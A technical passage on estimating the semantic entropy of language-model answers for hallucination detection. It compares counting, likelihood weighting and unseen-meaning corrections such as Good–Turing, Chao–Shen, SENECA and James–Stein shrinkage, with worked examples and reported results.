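Length normalisation replaces the sequence probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For an answer of T tokens the weight becomes p(s)^(1/T), which is 0.8 for both answers above. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as assuming that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. They consider the assumption roughly valid for some tasks and wrong for others. They also say that length normalisation has little theoretical justification despite its empirical success. In their tests of entropies over wordings, it had a large effect on CoQA,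 where the reference answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where most are a word or a short phrase.

The normalised weights are not probabilities. In the earlier example about St Peter's Basilica, the model answers "vatican" with probability 0.48 and "vatican city" with probability 0.32. With end tokens included, these answers have two and three tokens, so their normalised weights are √0.48 = 0.69 and ∛0.32 = 0.68. The weights add up to 1.38, although the model gives one of these two answers only 80% of the time. Subtracting this sum from 1 therefore doesn't give the total probability of the answers missing from the sample. The weights measure how predictable an answer was per token, so a long answer can score as highly as a short one.

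The normalised weights also tend to be close together, because typical token probabilities differ much less between answers than the products do. If all the weights are equal and the software keeps repeats, each cluster's weight is its share of the answers, which gives the discrete estimate. The algebra above leads to the same conclusion. A wording now contributes about n·p(s)^(1+1/T) in total, so for an answer of ten tokens the exponent drops from 2 to 1.1. Length normalisation therefore removes most of the double counting by removing most of the probability information.

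If the software drops repeated answers, equal weights do not reproduce the counting estimate, because each cluster's share becomes its share of the distinct wordings. The example has five distinct wordings, two for A and one for each of the other three meanings, so the estimate would be 1.33 nats, compared with 1.09 from counting. The table gives the results of all the variants for the same ten answers. Its last row assumes that every answer has four tokens.

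| Estimator | Each wording once | Repeats kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 formula, averaged over clusters | 2.50 | 2.03 |
| Averaged over answers | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| 2024 formula | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 2024 formula, length-normalised | 1.25 | 0.94 |

### Two faults in the 2024 code

Ciosek and colleagues reused the code of Farquhar and colleagues and found that it did not store the probabilities of the special tokens that end an answer. As a result, the probabilities of the generated sequences sometimes added up to more than one.

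In the Vatican example, leaving out the end token raises the weight of "vatican" from 0.48 to 0.80, and adding 0.32 for "vatican city" gives 1.12. If the model's only other answer is "rome", with probability 0.20, the correct shares of the two meanings are 0.80 and 0.20, and the entropy is 0.50 nats. Without the end token, the shares become 0.85 and 0.15, and the entropy falls to 0.43 nats. Rescaling makes the shares add up to one in both cases, so the error can't be detected from the final shares or entropy.

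Leaving out the end token changes the weight of any answer whose end was not certain. It matters most for short answers that are also the beginning of longer ones. The fault is easiest to notice when the probabilities sum to more than one, which Ciosek and colleagues say happened occasionally. The discrete estimator does not use these probabilities, so it is unaffected.

The other fault was that the code could place two copies of the same string in different clusters, because the entailment classifier is imperfect. Ciosek and colleagues call this rare. It splits one meaning into two, so it affects counting as well. For an estimator that counts each wording once, it is also unclear which cluster should receive the wording's probability. Putting identical strings in the same cluster before running the classifier prevents the problem.

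### Sampling from one distribution and scoring with another

The formulas assume that the probabilities used as weights come from the distribution that produced the answers, a requirement Kuhn and colleagues state explicitly. But software often changes the distribution before sampling, by adjusting the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens, and may still report the model's original probabilities.

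Suppose the two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are single-token answers, and the software samples at temperature 0.5. The probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and the semantic entropy is 0.066 nats. A sample of ten answers includes the rarer meaning only 12% of the time. If the software weights each distinct wording once by its original probability, the estimate is 0.325 in those samples and 0 in all others. The average estimate is 0.038, which is too low for both temperature 0.5 and temperature 1. If the software counts repeated answers separately, the weights approach the cubes of the original probabilities and the estimate falls towards 0.010.

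Truncation raises the probability of each token the sampler keeps, by a factor of up to 1/0.9 if it keeps just enough tokens at each step to cover 90% of the probability. The original probability of a ten-token answer can therefore be as low as 35% of its probability under the truncated sampler, compared with 73% for a three-token answer. Rescaling cancels only the factor that all the answers share, so longer answers tend to lose weight.

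Scoring the answers with the probabilities that apply after temperature and truncation solves both problems. McCabe and colleagues avoided them by sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. Hoche and colleagues truncated in the same way as Farquhar and colleagues, but their formula uses the plain product of the model's token probabilities. Counting needs no adjustment, because each cluster's share of the answers already reflects the distribution that produced them.

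### Weighting and counting compared on real models

McCabe and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues found little difference in AUROC between the two estimators, and that Nikitin and colleagues, who extended semantic entropy to graded similarities between answers, found the same. To find out why, McCabe and colleagues compared the cluster probabilities themselves. For each question, they computed the total variation distance between the counted and weighted shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. A distance of 0.05 means that moving 5% of the probability between clusters would turn one distribution into the other.

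The average distance ranged from 0.001, for Gemma-3-12B on HotpotQA, to 0.053, for Llama-3.1-8B on BioASQ. In the ten-answer example it is 0.13 if each wording is counted once and 0.25 if repeats are kept. Part of the gap comes from questions where all ten answers agree, because both methods then give the single cluster a share of 1 and the distance is 0. HotpotQA probably has many such questions.

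That explanation does not work for BioASQ, where the answers vary a great deal but the distance was still only 0.011 to 0.029 for the other four models. If repeats count and every answer's weight is within 10% of the average, the distance cannot exceed 0.05, but the raw probabilities of whole sentences usually differ by far more than 10%. McCabe and colleagues do not mention length normalisation, but distances this small suggest that their weights were nearly equal. If so, their comparison shows that nearly equal weights give almost the same result as counting, and it has little bearing on raw sequence probabilities. Their reference value from a hundred answers would then also be close to the value from counting those answers.

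Weighting did help on the three questions that distorted the discrete estimates for Gemma-3-12B. On each, the model produced only two meanings in a hundred answers, and the very rare one appeared by chance among the first ten. Counting then gives the rare meaning a probability of at least a tenth. Weighting by sequence probability gives it far less, and the likelihood-weighted estimates showed no visible distortion.

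Such cases are too uncommon to change the overall ranking. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how well they flagged wrong answers, and both estimators had a 95% interval for rank of 7th to 11th. Weighting can correct the estimated share of a rare meaning that happened to be sampled, but it can't account for meanings that were never sampled.

Ciosek and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they tested raw and length-normalised weights separately after fixing the two faults in the code. They used three models with 3 to 24 billion parameters and four question sets, with 800 test questions from each. The table shows the AUROC with five answers per question, averaged over the three models.

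| Questions | Counting | Raw weights | Length-normalised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.738 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.727 | 0.692 | 0.723 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.728 | 0.734 |
| All twelve combinations | 0.765 | 0.745 | 0.765 |

Raw weights did worse than counting in ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set. For Llama-2 on Natural Questions, the AUROC was 0.730 with counting, 0.701 with raw weights and 0.725 with length-normalised weights. Length normalisation brought the average back to that of counting, as expected if it makes the weights nearly equal. The drop from counting to raw weights was largest on Natural Questions and SQuAD and small on arithmetic and trivia. Answer length may explain this, since answers to arithmetic and trivia questions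 tend to be uniformly short, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Even with nine answers, the raw weights did worse than counting. The gap ranged from 0.002 to 0.033 across the four datasets for the Mistral model, and was 0.059 for Llama-3.2 on SQuAD.

With only two answers, the order reversed, and raw weights had the higher AUROC in all twelve combinations, averaging 0.696, against 0.677 for counting and 0.685 for length-normalised weights. Counting gives every disagreement between two answers the same score, whereas weighting gives a lower score when one answer is more likely than the other. This finer scale helps more with two answers than with five, where counting already has seven possible values.

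The intervals around these figures are too narrow for general conclusions. Scores that use no repeated samples have an interval of ±0.000, so the intervals seem to cover only variation in which answers were sampled, not in which 800 questions were chosen. A difference of 0.01 on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence, and the pattern across the twelve combinations is better evidence than any single row.

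Hoche and colleagues ran a larger comparison with twenty answers per question, on three text models and three models that also take images. Each model answered three sets of questions. Across the eighteen combinations, the average AUROC was 0.610 with weighting and 0.612 with counting, and the two methods' averages on each question set differed by at most 0.006.

Hoche and colleagues' formula uses raw sequence probabilities, yet weighting did not fall as far behind counting as it did for Ciosek and colleagues. The two studies differ in their models, questions, sample sizes and truncation, any of which could explain the difference. Hoche and colleagues also repeated the comparison with clusters from an encoder they had trained to recognise answers that state the same fact. Weighting then averaged 0.726 and counting 0.724. The new clusters raised both averages by more than 0.11, over fifty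 times the difference between weighting and counting.

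## Correcting the counts for meanings that never appeared

Counting and likelihood weighting both assign zero probability to meanings that are absent from the sample. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they survey species, because rare ones escape the traps. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two years. Statisticians call this the unseen-species problem. Their solutions apply directly to language models if we treat each sampled answer as a trapped butterfly and its meaning as the species.

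### Estimating the missing mass from the singletons

A sample contains no unseen meanings, but it does show how often new meanings were still turning up. Set one of the ten answers aside and check whether its meaning occurs among the other nine. If the answer is a singleton, it does not, so this answer would have added a new meaning to the nine. Repeating the check for every answer finds a new meaning in f₁ cases out of n, where f₁ is the number of singletons. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is this fraction:

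M̂ = f₁/n.

In the ten-answer example, C and D are singletons, so the estimated probability that the next answer has a meaning not found in the first ten is 0.2. Good (1953) published the method in *The population frequencies of species* and credited Alan Turing with the formula behind it.

The algebra is short. A meaning with probability p appears exactly once in n answers with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all meanings and dividing by n gives the average of the estimate:

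E[f₁/n] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The right-hand side is also the average missing mass after n − 1 answers, because a meaning with probability p is absent from n − 1 answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ and then adds p to the missing mass. *Forking* (2026), which uses the identity to study how often a text continues in a way not seen before, points out that f₁/n therefore estimates the missing mass for a sample one answer smaller. On average, the estimate is slightly too high for the full sample, by at most 1/n.

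The estimate can be unreliable for a single sample even when its average error is small. For the model with two meanings of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer meaning is absent from 35% of samples of ten. The missing mass is then 0.1, but there are no singletons, so the estimate is 0. In another 39% of samples, the rarer meaning appears once, so nothing is missing but the estimate is 0.1. The estimate is therefore wrong in about three samples out of four, although its average (0.039) is close to the average missing mass (0.035).

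Good noted that the results apply better to larger samples. McCabe and Huang cite a later result that, for large n, the worst-case mean squared error is at least about 0.608/n. If that held at ten answers, the typical error in the worst case would be at least about 0.25, on a quantity between 0 and 1.

### The Chao–Shen estimator

Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen turned the Good–Turing estimate into an entropy estimator in 2003. Their method has two steps.

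The observed shares add up to one, which leaves no probability for the missing meanings, so Chao and Shen first multiply each share by the estimated coverage, Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n. In the example the coverage is 0.8, and the shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 shrink to 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. The entropy sum over these four meanings is now 1.05 nats, less than the 1.09 from counting, because the missing 0.2 doesn't contribute to the sum yet.

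The second step adds a contribution for the meanings that did not appear. It uses a device from survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observed item by its chance of being in the sample. A meaning with probability p appears at least once in n answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that chance is one half. The meaning's term −p log p then enters the sum in half of all samples, so doubling it whenever it does appear gives the right average. With the true probabilities, this would remove the bias completely. Chao and Shen use the shrunken shares p̃(c) = Ĉq(c) in their place:

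Ĥ_CS = −Σ p̃(c) log p̃(c) / (1 − (1 − p̃(c))ⁿ).

The table works this out for the example.

| Meaning | Observed share | Shrunken share | −p̃ log p̃ | Chance of appearing in ten answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |

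The total is 1.42 nats, compared with 1.09 from counting and 1.24 after the Miller–Madow correction. Meaning A was almost certain to appear in the sample, so its term hardly changes. C and D each had only a 57% chance of appearing, so their terms are multiplied by about 1.8. The extra 0.8 accounts for similarly likely meanings that the sample missed.

Most of the increase comes from the division, which gives 1.37 nats when applied to the unshrunken shares. Shrinking the shares first adds only 0.05 nats. But *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* explains that the division alone is not enough, because the observed shares are too high when some meanings are missing. This makes the estimated chances of appearing too high and the correction too small.

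### Where the correction fails

The first step depends entirely on the number of singletons, which can change a great deal when a single answer changes. The next table gives both estimates for several ways ten answers can split.

| Cluster sizes | Singletons | Counting | Chao–Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 8, 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
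| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.09 | 1.42 |
| 2, 2 and six singletons | 6 | 2.03 | 3.02 |
| 2 and eight singletons | 8 | 2.16 | 3.81 |
| ten singletons | 10 | 2.30 | undefined |

If no meaning appears exactly once, the estimated coverage is 1 and Chao–Shen does not shrink the shares. It still divides each meaning's term by the estimated probability that the meaning appears in the sample, but the result is close to the counting estimate. For a unanimous sample the result is exactly 0, so Chao–Shen is no better than Miller–Madow at accounting for a rare meaning that the sample missed.

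Unanimous samples can be very common, even when the answer is wrong. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven question sets, usually with ten answers per question. Among the questions that produced a hallucination, the share with all answers in a single cluster ranged from 39% to 99% across the sets. They grouped answers by text-embedding similarity, which may merge answers that differ only in a name or a figure, so some of this agreement could be a clustering error. Either way, such a sample has no singletons, so the Chao–Shen correction leaves the entropy estimate unchanged.

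At the other extreme, ten singletons give an estimated coverage of 0. Every share shrinks to 0, so each term becomes 0 log 0 divided by 0. The *infomeasure* software library, which McCabe and Huang used in their comparisons, avoids this by counting nine singletons instead of ten. The coverage is then 0.1, each share is 0.01, and the estimate is 4.82 nats.

Samples made up mostly of singletons also show why the estimator has a high variance. Suppose a model has fifty equally likely meanings, with an entropy of 3.91 nats. Ten answers all differ in meaning 38% of the time, contain exactly one matching pair 42% of the time, and contain two pairs 14% of the time. With the library's rule, Chao–Shen returns 4.82, 3.81 and 3.02 nats respectively, so each additional pair lowers the estimate by 0.8 to 1.0 nats. Counting returns 2.30, 2.16 and 2.03 nats, which vary less but are always far too low.

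When the answers have only a few meanings, the Chao–Shen estimator's extra variance can outweigh its reduction in bias. For the model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average Chao–Shen estimate from ten answers is 0.352 nats, against a true value of 0.325. Its bias of +0.027 is less than half the size of the discrete estimator's −0.059. But its mean squared error is 0.068, higher than the discrete estimator's 0.049 and Miller–Madow's 0.056.

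Clustering errors distort these corrected estimates more than they distort counting estimates. A paraphrase that the classifier fails to match usually becomes a singleton, which the Chao–Shen estimator uses as evidence of unseen meanings. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about Good–Turing estimates from text grouped by its surface form, and therefore treats them as upper bounds. In the ten-answer example, if the classifier separates one of the six A answers from the other five, the discrete estimate rises from 1.09 to 1.36 nats and the Chao–Shen estimate rises from 1.42 to 1.81 nats.

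### The number of possible meanings

Dividing the number of observed meanings k by the estimated coverage gives an estimate of how many meanings the model could produce:

Ŝ = k/Ĉ = kn/(n − f₁).

In the example this is 4 × 10/8 = 5, so one meaning would be missing. The number of missing meanings is the missing mass divided by the average estimated probability of an observed meaning. The four observed meanings share an estimated probability of 0.8, or 0.2 each on average, so the missing 0.2 is enough for one more.

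Dividing the number of observed meanings, k, by the estimated coverage, Ĉ, works only if the meanings are roughly equally likely. Coverage is a share of probability, but k/Ĉ uses it as a share of the number of meanings. Suppose a model has one meaning with probability 0.9 and ten more with probability 0.01 each, and nine of ten sampled answers have the common meaning while the other has a rare one. The true coverage is 0.91, but the sample contains only two of the eleven meanings. Even with the exact coverage, the estimate would be 2/0.91 ≈ 2.2. Unseen meanings tend to be rarer than the ones that appeared, so the formula usually underestimates the number of meanings.

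The literature mixes the two kinds of coverage. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of all possible meanings that appeared, but estimate it with 1 − f₁/n, which estimates the probability covered. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* and McCabe and Huang both define coverage as a share of probability, which is what Good–Turing estimates.

Ecologists have other formulas for the number of species. One of the best known, Chao1, also uses f₂, the number of meanings that appear exactly twice, and estimates k + f₁²/(2f₂). In the example f₂ is 1, so the estimate is 6. A version that corrects for bias and still works when f₂ is 0 gives 4.5. Three standard formulas thus give 0.5, 1 and 2 missing meanings for the same ten answers. Good mostly did not try to estimate the number of unseen species.

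The number of reference answers to a question is no substitute for the number of meanings a model can produce. McCabe and colleagues had a person group a hundred GPT-4o-mini answers by meaning for each question in POTATO, their set of 131 questions with several right answers each. The number of meanings in the model's answers correlated only weakly with the number of correct answers. A question may have hundreds of correct answers, of which a model only ever gives a few.

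In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of the number of meanings from smaller samples with the number found in a hundred answers. They pooled questions from five sets and used models of up to about 8 billion parameters. With ten answers, the count of observed meanings was off by 3.65 on average and the Good–Turing estimate by 3.30, only a tenth less. With fifty answers, the errors were 1.54 and 1.43. A hundred answers also miss some meanings, so the errors relative to the true number are probably larger.

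### The hybrid estimator

McCabe and colleagues designed their hybrid estimator for the two extreme cases, in which the Good–Turing estimate either adds no missing meanings or is undefined. The hybrid also uses the similarity between answers. Its spectral count treats the answers as a network linked by entailment probabilities. The network's eigenvalues give one number between 0 and 1 per answer, and the count is the sum of these numbers, so answers in k cleanly separated groups give a total of k. The hybrid estimate of the number of meanings is the larger of this count and the Good–Turing estimate, kn/(n − f₁). If every answer is a singleton, the hybrid estimate is the spectral count alone.

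To estimate entropy, they replace the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula with k/Ŝ. In the example, a spectral count of 5 or less leaves the Chao–Shen estimate of 1.42 nats unchanged. A count of 6 would multiply the shares by 4/6 and raise the estimate to 1.45 nats, so the result is not very sensitive to the number of meanings here.

The hybrid can give a positive estimate on unanimous samples, where counting and Chao–Shen return 0. Its spectral count is at least 1, and it is above 1 if the classifier is less than certain that the answers entail one another. A count of 1.2 gives an estimate of 0.15 nats.

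For ten singletons, the hybrid returns a finite value but does not correct the coverage. The spectral count is a sum of ten numbers of at most 1, so it cannot exceed 10, and k/Ŝ is at least 1. The shares therefore do not shrink, and only the division by the chance of appearing corrects for unseen meanings. The estimate is about 3.5 or 3.6 nats for any spectral count between 5 and 10, well above the 2.30 from counting and well below the 4.82 from the library's version of Chao–Shen.

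The table shows the mean squared errors with ten answers, measured against the likelihood-weighted estimate from a hundred answers. The first row for each question set is the average over the five models that McCabe and colleagues tested.

| Questions | Model | Counting | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | average of five | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| HotpotQA | Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
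| SQuAD 2.0 | average of five | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Mistral-7B | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| POTATO | average of five | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| POTATO | Mistral-7B | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| BioASQ | average of five | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| BioASQ | Mistral-7B | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The hybrid had the lowest error and Chao–Shen the second lowest in all twenty combinations of model and question set. The gains were largest where the answers varied most. For Mistral on BioASQ, the root-mean-square error fell from 1.43 nats with counting to 1.14 with Chao–Shen and 0.85 with the hybrid. An error of 0.85 nats is still large, and the hybrid also tends to underestimate the reference value.

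Some of the hybrid's lead over Chao–Shen may come from samples in which all ten answers differ. The reference value is computed from a hundred answers, so it cannot exceed log 100 = 4.61 nats. If McCabe and colleagues' code treated ten singletons as the library does, Chao–Shen gave 4.82 for each of these samples, which is always above the reference, while the hybrid's 3.5 was a safer guess. The reference is also too low when a question has many rare meanings, so an estimator that corrects upwards by the right amount is scored as overestimating. The evidence that the hybrid beats counting is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats Chao–Shen.

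The hybrid also has a weakness in estimating coverage as k/Ŝ, the fraction of meanings observed, which can differ greatly from the probability they cover. The earlier model with one meaning of probability 0.9 and ten of 0.01 has an entropy of 0.56 nats. For a 9–1 split, Chao–Shen gives 0.53 nats, which is nearly right. If the spectral count found the correct number of meanings, eleven, k/Ŝ would be 2/11 = 0.18, although the sample covers 91% of the probability. The hybrid would then return 0.79 nats, so the correct count would make the entropy estimate worse.

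The hybrid estimates were higher than the reference entropies on average for one model, Gemma-3-12B on POTATO. McCabe and colleagues traced this to the same three questions that distorted the discrete estimates. In each, a very rare meaning happened to appear among the first ten answers. All three reference entropies were below 0.05 nats, and one was below 0.005, but the hybrid estimates were about ten times as large. Removing the most extreme question restored the usual pattern.

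Any method that relies on singletons will make this mistake. Suppose a very rare meaning turns up once in ten answers and the other nine share one meaning. Counting gives an entropy of 0.33 nats, which is too high because the rare meaning's share is inflated to a tenth. Chao–Shen starts from the same share and adds a correction for missing meanings because there is a singleton, which raises the estimate to 0.53 nats.

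Pan and colleagues tested the hybrid's count of meanings along with their own method, SHADE, which combines a different spectral count with a version of Good–Turing that also uses the meanings seen twice. With five answers, the average error in the number of meanings was 3.52 for the hybrid and 2.86 for SHADE. With ten, the errors were 3.06 and 3.01. The spectral count alone had an error of 3.51 with ten answers and 2.47 with fifty, compared with 1.54 for counting the observed clusters with fifty. Similarity between answers seems to help mainly when there are few answers.

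### SENECA

McCabe and Huang published SENECA in May 2026. It keeps the Chao–Shen formula for the entropy but replaces the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass with one based on all the cluster sizes, not just the number of singletons.

The starting point is the average missing mass after n answers, Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. McCabe and Huang split this sum into the meanings that appeared and those that did not. If the missing mass is m, the observed meanings share the remaining 1 − m, so a reasonable estimate for each is (1 − m)q(c). The unseen meanings share m. If there are ν of them (the Greek letter nu) and nothing distinguishes one from another, each gets m/ν. With these values in the sum, the missing mass must satisfy

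m = Σ (1 − m)q(c)[1 − (1 − m)q(c)]ⁿ + m(1 − m/ν)ⁿ,

where the first sum runs over the observed clusters. The unknown m appears on both sides. A value that makes them equal is called a fixed point, and a standard numerical routine finds it by starting from 0.5 and repeatedly improving the guess. McCabe and Huang proved that there is exactly one solution between 0 and 1 as long as ν stays within certain limits, which for ten answers are 1 and 32.4.

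The cluster shares and the number of answers in the equation come from the sample, but the number of unseen meanings, ν, has to be estimated separately. If we take ν to be 1 in the ten-answer example, as the Good–Turing count suggests, the missing mass m is 0.13. On the right-hand side of the equation, the observed meanings contribute 0.096 and the unseen one 0.032. With a coverage of 0.87, the Chao–Shen formula gives an entropy of 1.41 nats. If we assume four unseen meanings instead, the missing mass rises to 0.22 but the entropy only to 1.43 nats.

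The entropy estimate's insensitivity to the estimated number of meanings matters because ten answers provide little information about that number. By default, SENECA uses an estimator that assumes a minimum probability for every possible meaning, which is 1/35 for a sample of ten in which at least one meaning appears only once. Many real questions will have meanings less probable than that. McCabe and Huang tried three other estimators of the number of meanings. Over all the ways ten answers can split among meanings, the estimates from two different methods differed on average by 38% of the number of observed meanings, yet the resulting entropy estimates had nearly the same errors.

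SENECA needs no special rule for ten singletons. Even with ν at its upper limit, the missing mass is 0.79 and the estimate is 4.23 nats. For a unanimous sample, the solution is m = 0, so the estimate is 0, the same as from counting.

The equation also relies on two approximations. First, it sets the missing mass of one sample equal to an average over many samples, which works well only if the missing mass varies little between samples. For the model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the missing mass is usually either 0 or 0.1, and never close to its average of 0.035. Second, the equation treats all unseen meanings as equally likely, which is false for most of the distributions in McCabe and Huang's tests.

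Those tests used eight families of distributions in versions with 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 categories, 72 distributions in all. They compared SENECA with seven other estimators on a thousand samples of size ten from each distribution. The table gives the root-mean-squared errors in nats for four of the families. "Few" averages over the distributions with at most ten categories and "many" over those with twenty to fifty.

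| Distribution | Categories | Counting | James–Stein | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | few | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | many | 1.39 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Zipf (r-th category proportional to 1/r) | few | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Zipf (r-th category proportional to 1/r) | many | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Steeper Zipf (1/r^1.5) | few | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
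| Steeper Zipf (1/r^1.5) | many | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Random, uneven (Dirichlet 0.5) | few | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Random, uneven (Dirichlet 0.5) | many | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

With more categories than answers, SENECA had the lowest error in all eight families. Its lead was largest when the categories were equally likely, with about a third of the error from counting. On the steeper Zipf distribution, it tied with Chao–Shen and an older correction by Grassberger at 0.56. This fits the assumption that unseen meanings are equally likely, which is exactly true for equally likely categories but badly wrong for the steeper Zipf distribution.

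McCabe and Huang repeated the experiment with samples of twenty answers and up to a hundred categories. On uniform distributions with more categories than answers, SENECA's error was 0.43 and Chao–Shen's was 0.65. On the Zipf distribution, Chao–Shen's error was slightly lower, at 0.51 against 0.52. SENECA's advantage on uneven distributions therefore seems confined to very small samples. Models often give one or two common answers and a tail of rare ones, so the Zipf results are probably a better guide to semantic entropy than the uniform ones.

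Every method gave only rough estimates of the missing mass. With ten answers drawn from many equally likely categories, the typical error was 0.20 for Good–Turing and 0.16 for SENECA. On the steeper Zipf distribution, the errors were 0.19 and 0.17, and two other published methods did better than both. SENECA's lower entropy errors therefore do not come from precise estimates of the missing mass. Its entropy estimates vary less from sample to sample than Chao–Shen's, in exchange for some bias.

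The method also did well on real ecological data. McCabe and Huang took 58 collections of tropical insects, treated each as a complete population, and drew samples of 10 to 50. Ranked by error across all collections and sample sizes, SENECA came first and Chao–Shen was among the next best. On language models, they measured only how well SENECA picks out wrong answers, not how accurately it estimates semantic entropy.

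### James–Stein shrinkage

Chao–Shen and SENECA shrink all the observed shares by the same factor. James–Stein shrinkage pulls them towards equality. *Entropy Inference and the James-Stein Estimator* mixes the observed shares with a uniform distribution over K categories:

p̂(c) = λ/K + (1 − λ)q(c).

The observed shares are unbiased but noisy, while the uniform distribution has no noise but is usually wrong. The weight λ comes from the sample and balances the two:

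λ = (1 − Σ q(c)²) / ((n − 1) Σ (1/K − q(c))²).

The second sum runs over all K categories, with q(c) = 0 for those that did not appear. λ is large when the shares are already close to uniform, because the differences between them may then be noise. The method caps λ at 1, then applies the ordinary entropy formula to the mixed shares.

The method assumes that K is known. If the example has four possible meanings, λ is 0.38 and the shares become 0.47, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.16, which gives an entropy of 1.27 nats. The estimate rises to 1.37 with five meanings and 1.53 with eight. The choice of K affects the estimate much more than the choice of ν does in SENECA, because the unseen categories enter the entropy sum directly.

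In McCabe and Huang's simulations, James–Stein had the lowest error on several uneven distributions with at most ten categories. On the Dirichlet family in the table, its error was 0.26, compared with 0.29 for SENECA. With twenty or more categories, James–Stein was hardly better than counting. McCabe and Huang suggest it may be the better choice when the sample is known to be large enough for the number of categories.

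An error of 1.35 on uniform distributions is surprising because shrinkage pulls the estimated shares towards a uniform distribution, which should have brought the estimate close to the right answer if K was correct. The software probably used the number of observed categories, k, as K, which limits the estimate to log k. In the simulations in *Entropy Inference and the James-Stein Estimator*, where K was known and fixed at 1,000, shrinkage was among the three best of nine methods and did about as well as Chao–Shen. It still performed well when half of the thousand categories could never occur, which made K too large.

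Shrinkage is therefore most attractive when the question fixes the possible meanings, as a multiple-choice question does. For open questions, K has to come from one of the unreliable estimates above or from a prior on the number of meanings. The mixture is equivalent to a Bayesian estimate. With five possible meanings in the example, it gives the same shares as adding 0.83 imaginary answers to every cluster, including the empty one, and then dividing by the new total.

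## Using sequence probabilities to measure what was not sampled

Count-based corrections have to estimate the missing probability. If the model returns log-probabilities, we can compute part of it exactly by adding up the sequence probabilities of the distinct wordings in the sample and subtracting from one. In the ten-answer example, the probabilities of the five wordings add up to 0.62, so 0.38 of the model's probability lies on wordings that did not appear. The 2024 formula divides by 0.62, which discards the remaining 0.38.

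### An upper limit on the missing mass

The leftover is the total probability of the unsampled wordings, some of which are further ways of giving answers A to D. The missing mass includes only the probability of unsampled meanings, so it can be anything from 0 to 0.38. The Good–Turing estimate of 0.2 lies within this range. Applied to wordings, Good–Turing also gives 0.2, because two of the five wordings appeared once. For this sample, that is only about half the true figure of 0.38.

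The limit is most useful for samples that Good–Turing handles badly. For the model with two meanings of probability 0.9 and 0.1, each with a single wording, the leftover probability is 0.1 if only the common meaning has appeared and 0 once both have. This always equals the missing mass, whereas the Good–Turing estimate is usually wrong. If ten answers all differ in meaning, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 1, but if their wordings hold 0.7 of the probability, the missing mass cannot exceed 0.3.

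The entropy is uncertain even when the leftover probability is known. In the example, if all of the 0.38 belongs to meaning A, the entropy is 0.61 nats, the lowest value these probabilities allow. If it belongs to one new meaning, the entropy is 1.19 nats, and if it is split among 38 new meanings with a probability of 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.57 nats. The entropy has no upper limit. The probabilities of the sampled sequences also set a lower limit on the probability of each meaning, and some Bayesian estimators use these limits.

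The subtraction requires raw probabilities that include the end token and come from the distribution that produced the answers. Common practice rules out the subtraction. For example, *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) length-normalises the probabilities and then rescales the cluster probabilities to sum to one. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) keeps the leftover probability, but in a setting where the researcher lists the possible meanings in advance. It computes the probability of each candidate phrase directly and reports the rest separately as "unexpressed mass".

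### The leftover as a score

In 2025, Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the unsampled probability alone as an uncertainty score. They ran one model, the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, on 500 TriviaQA questions, asking for short answers in one run and full sentences in another. The unsampled probability did about as well as entropy computed over wordings. It also did as well with one sampled answer as with several, while the entropy-based scores depended on the number of answers.

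With only one sampled answer, counting and the 2024 formula both return 0 for every question, so neither can separate right answers from wrong ones. The leftover probability, which is one minus the probability of that answer, still differs between questions.

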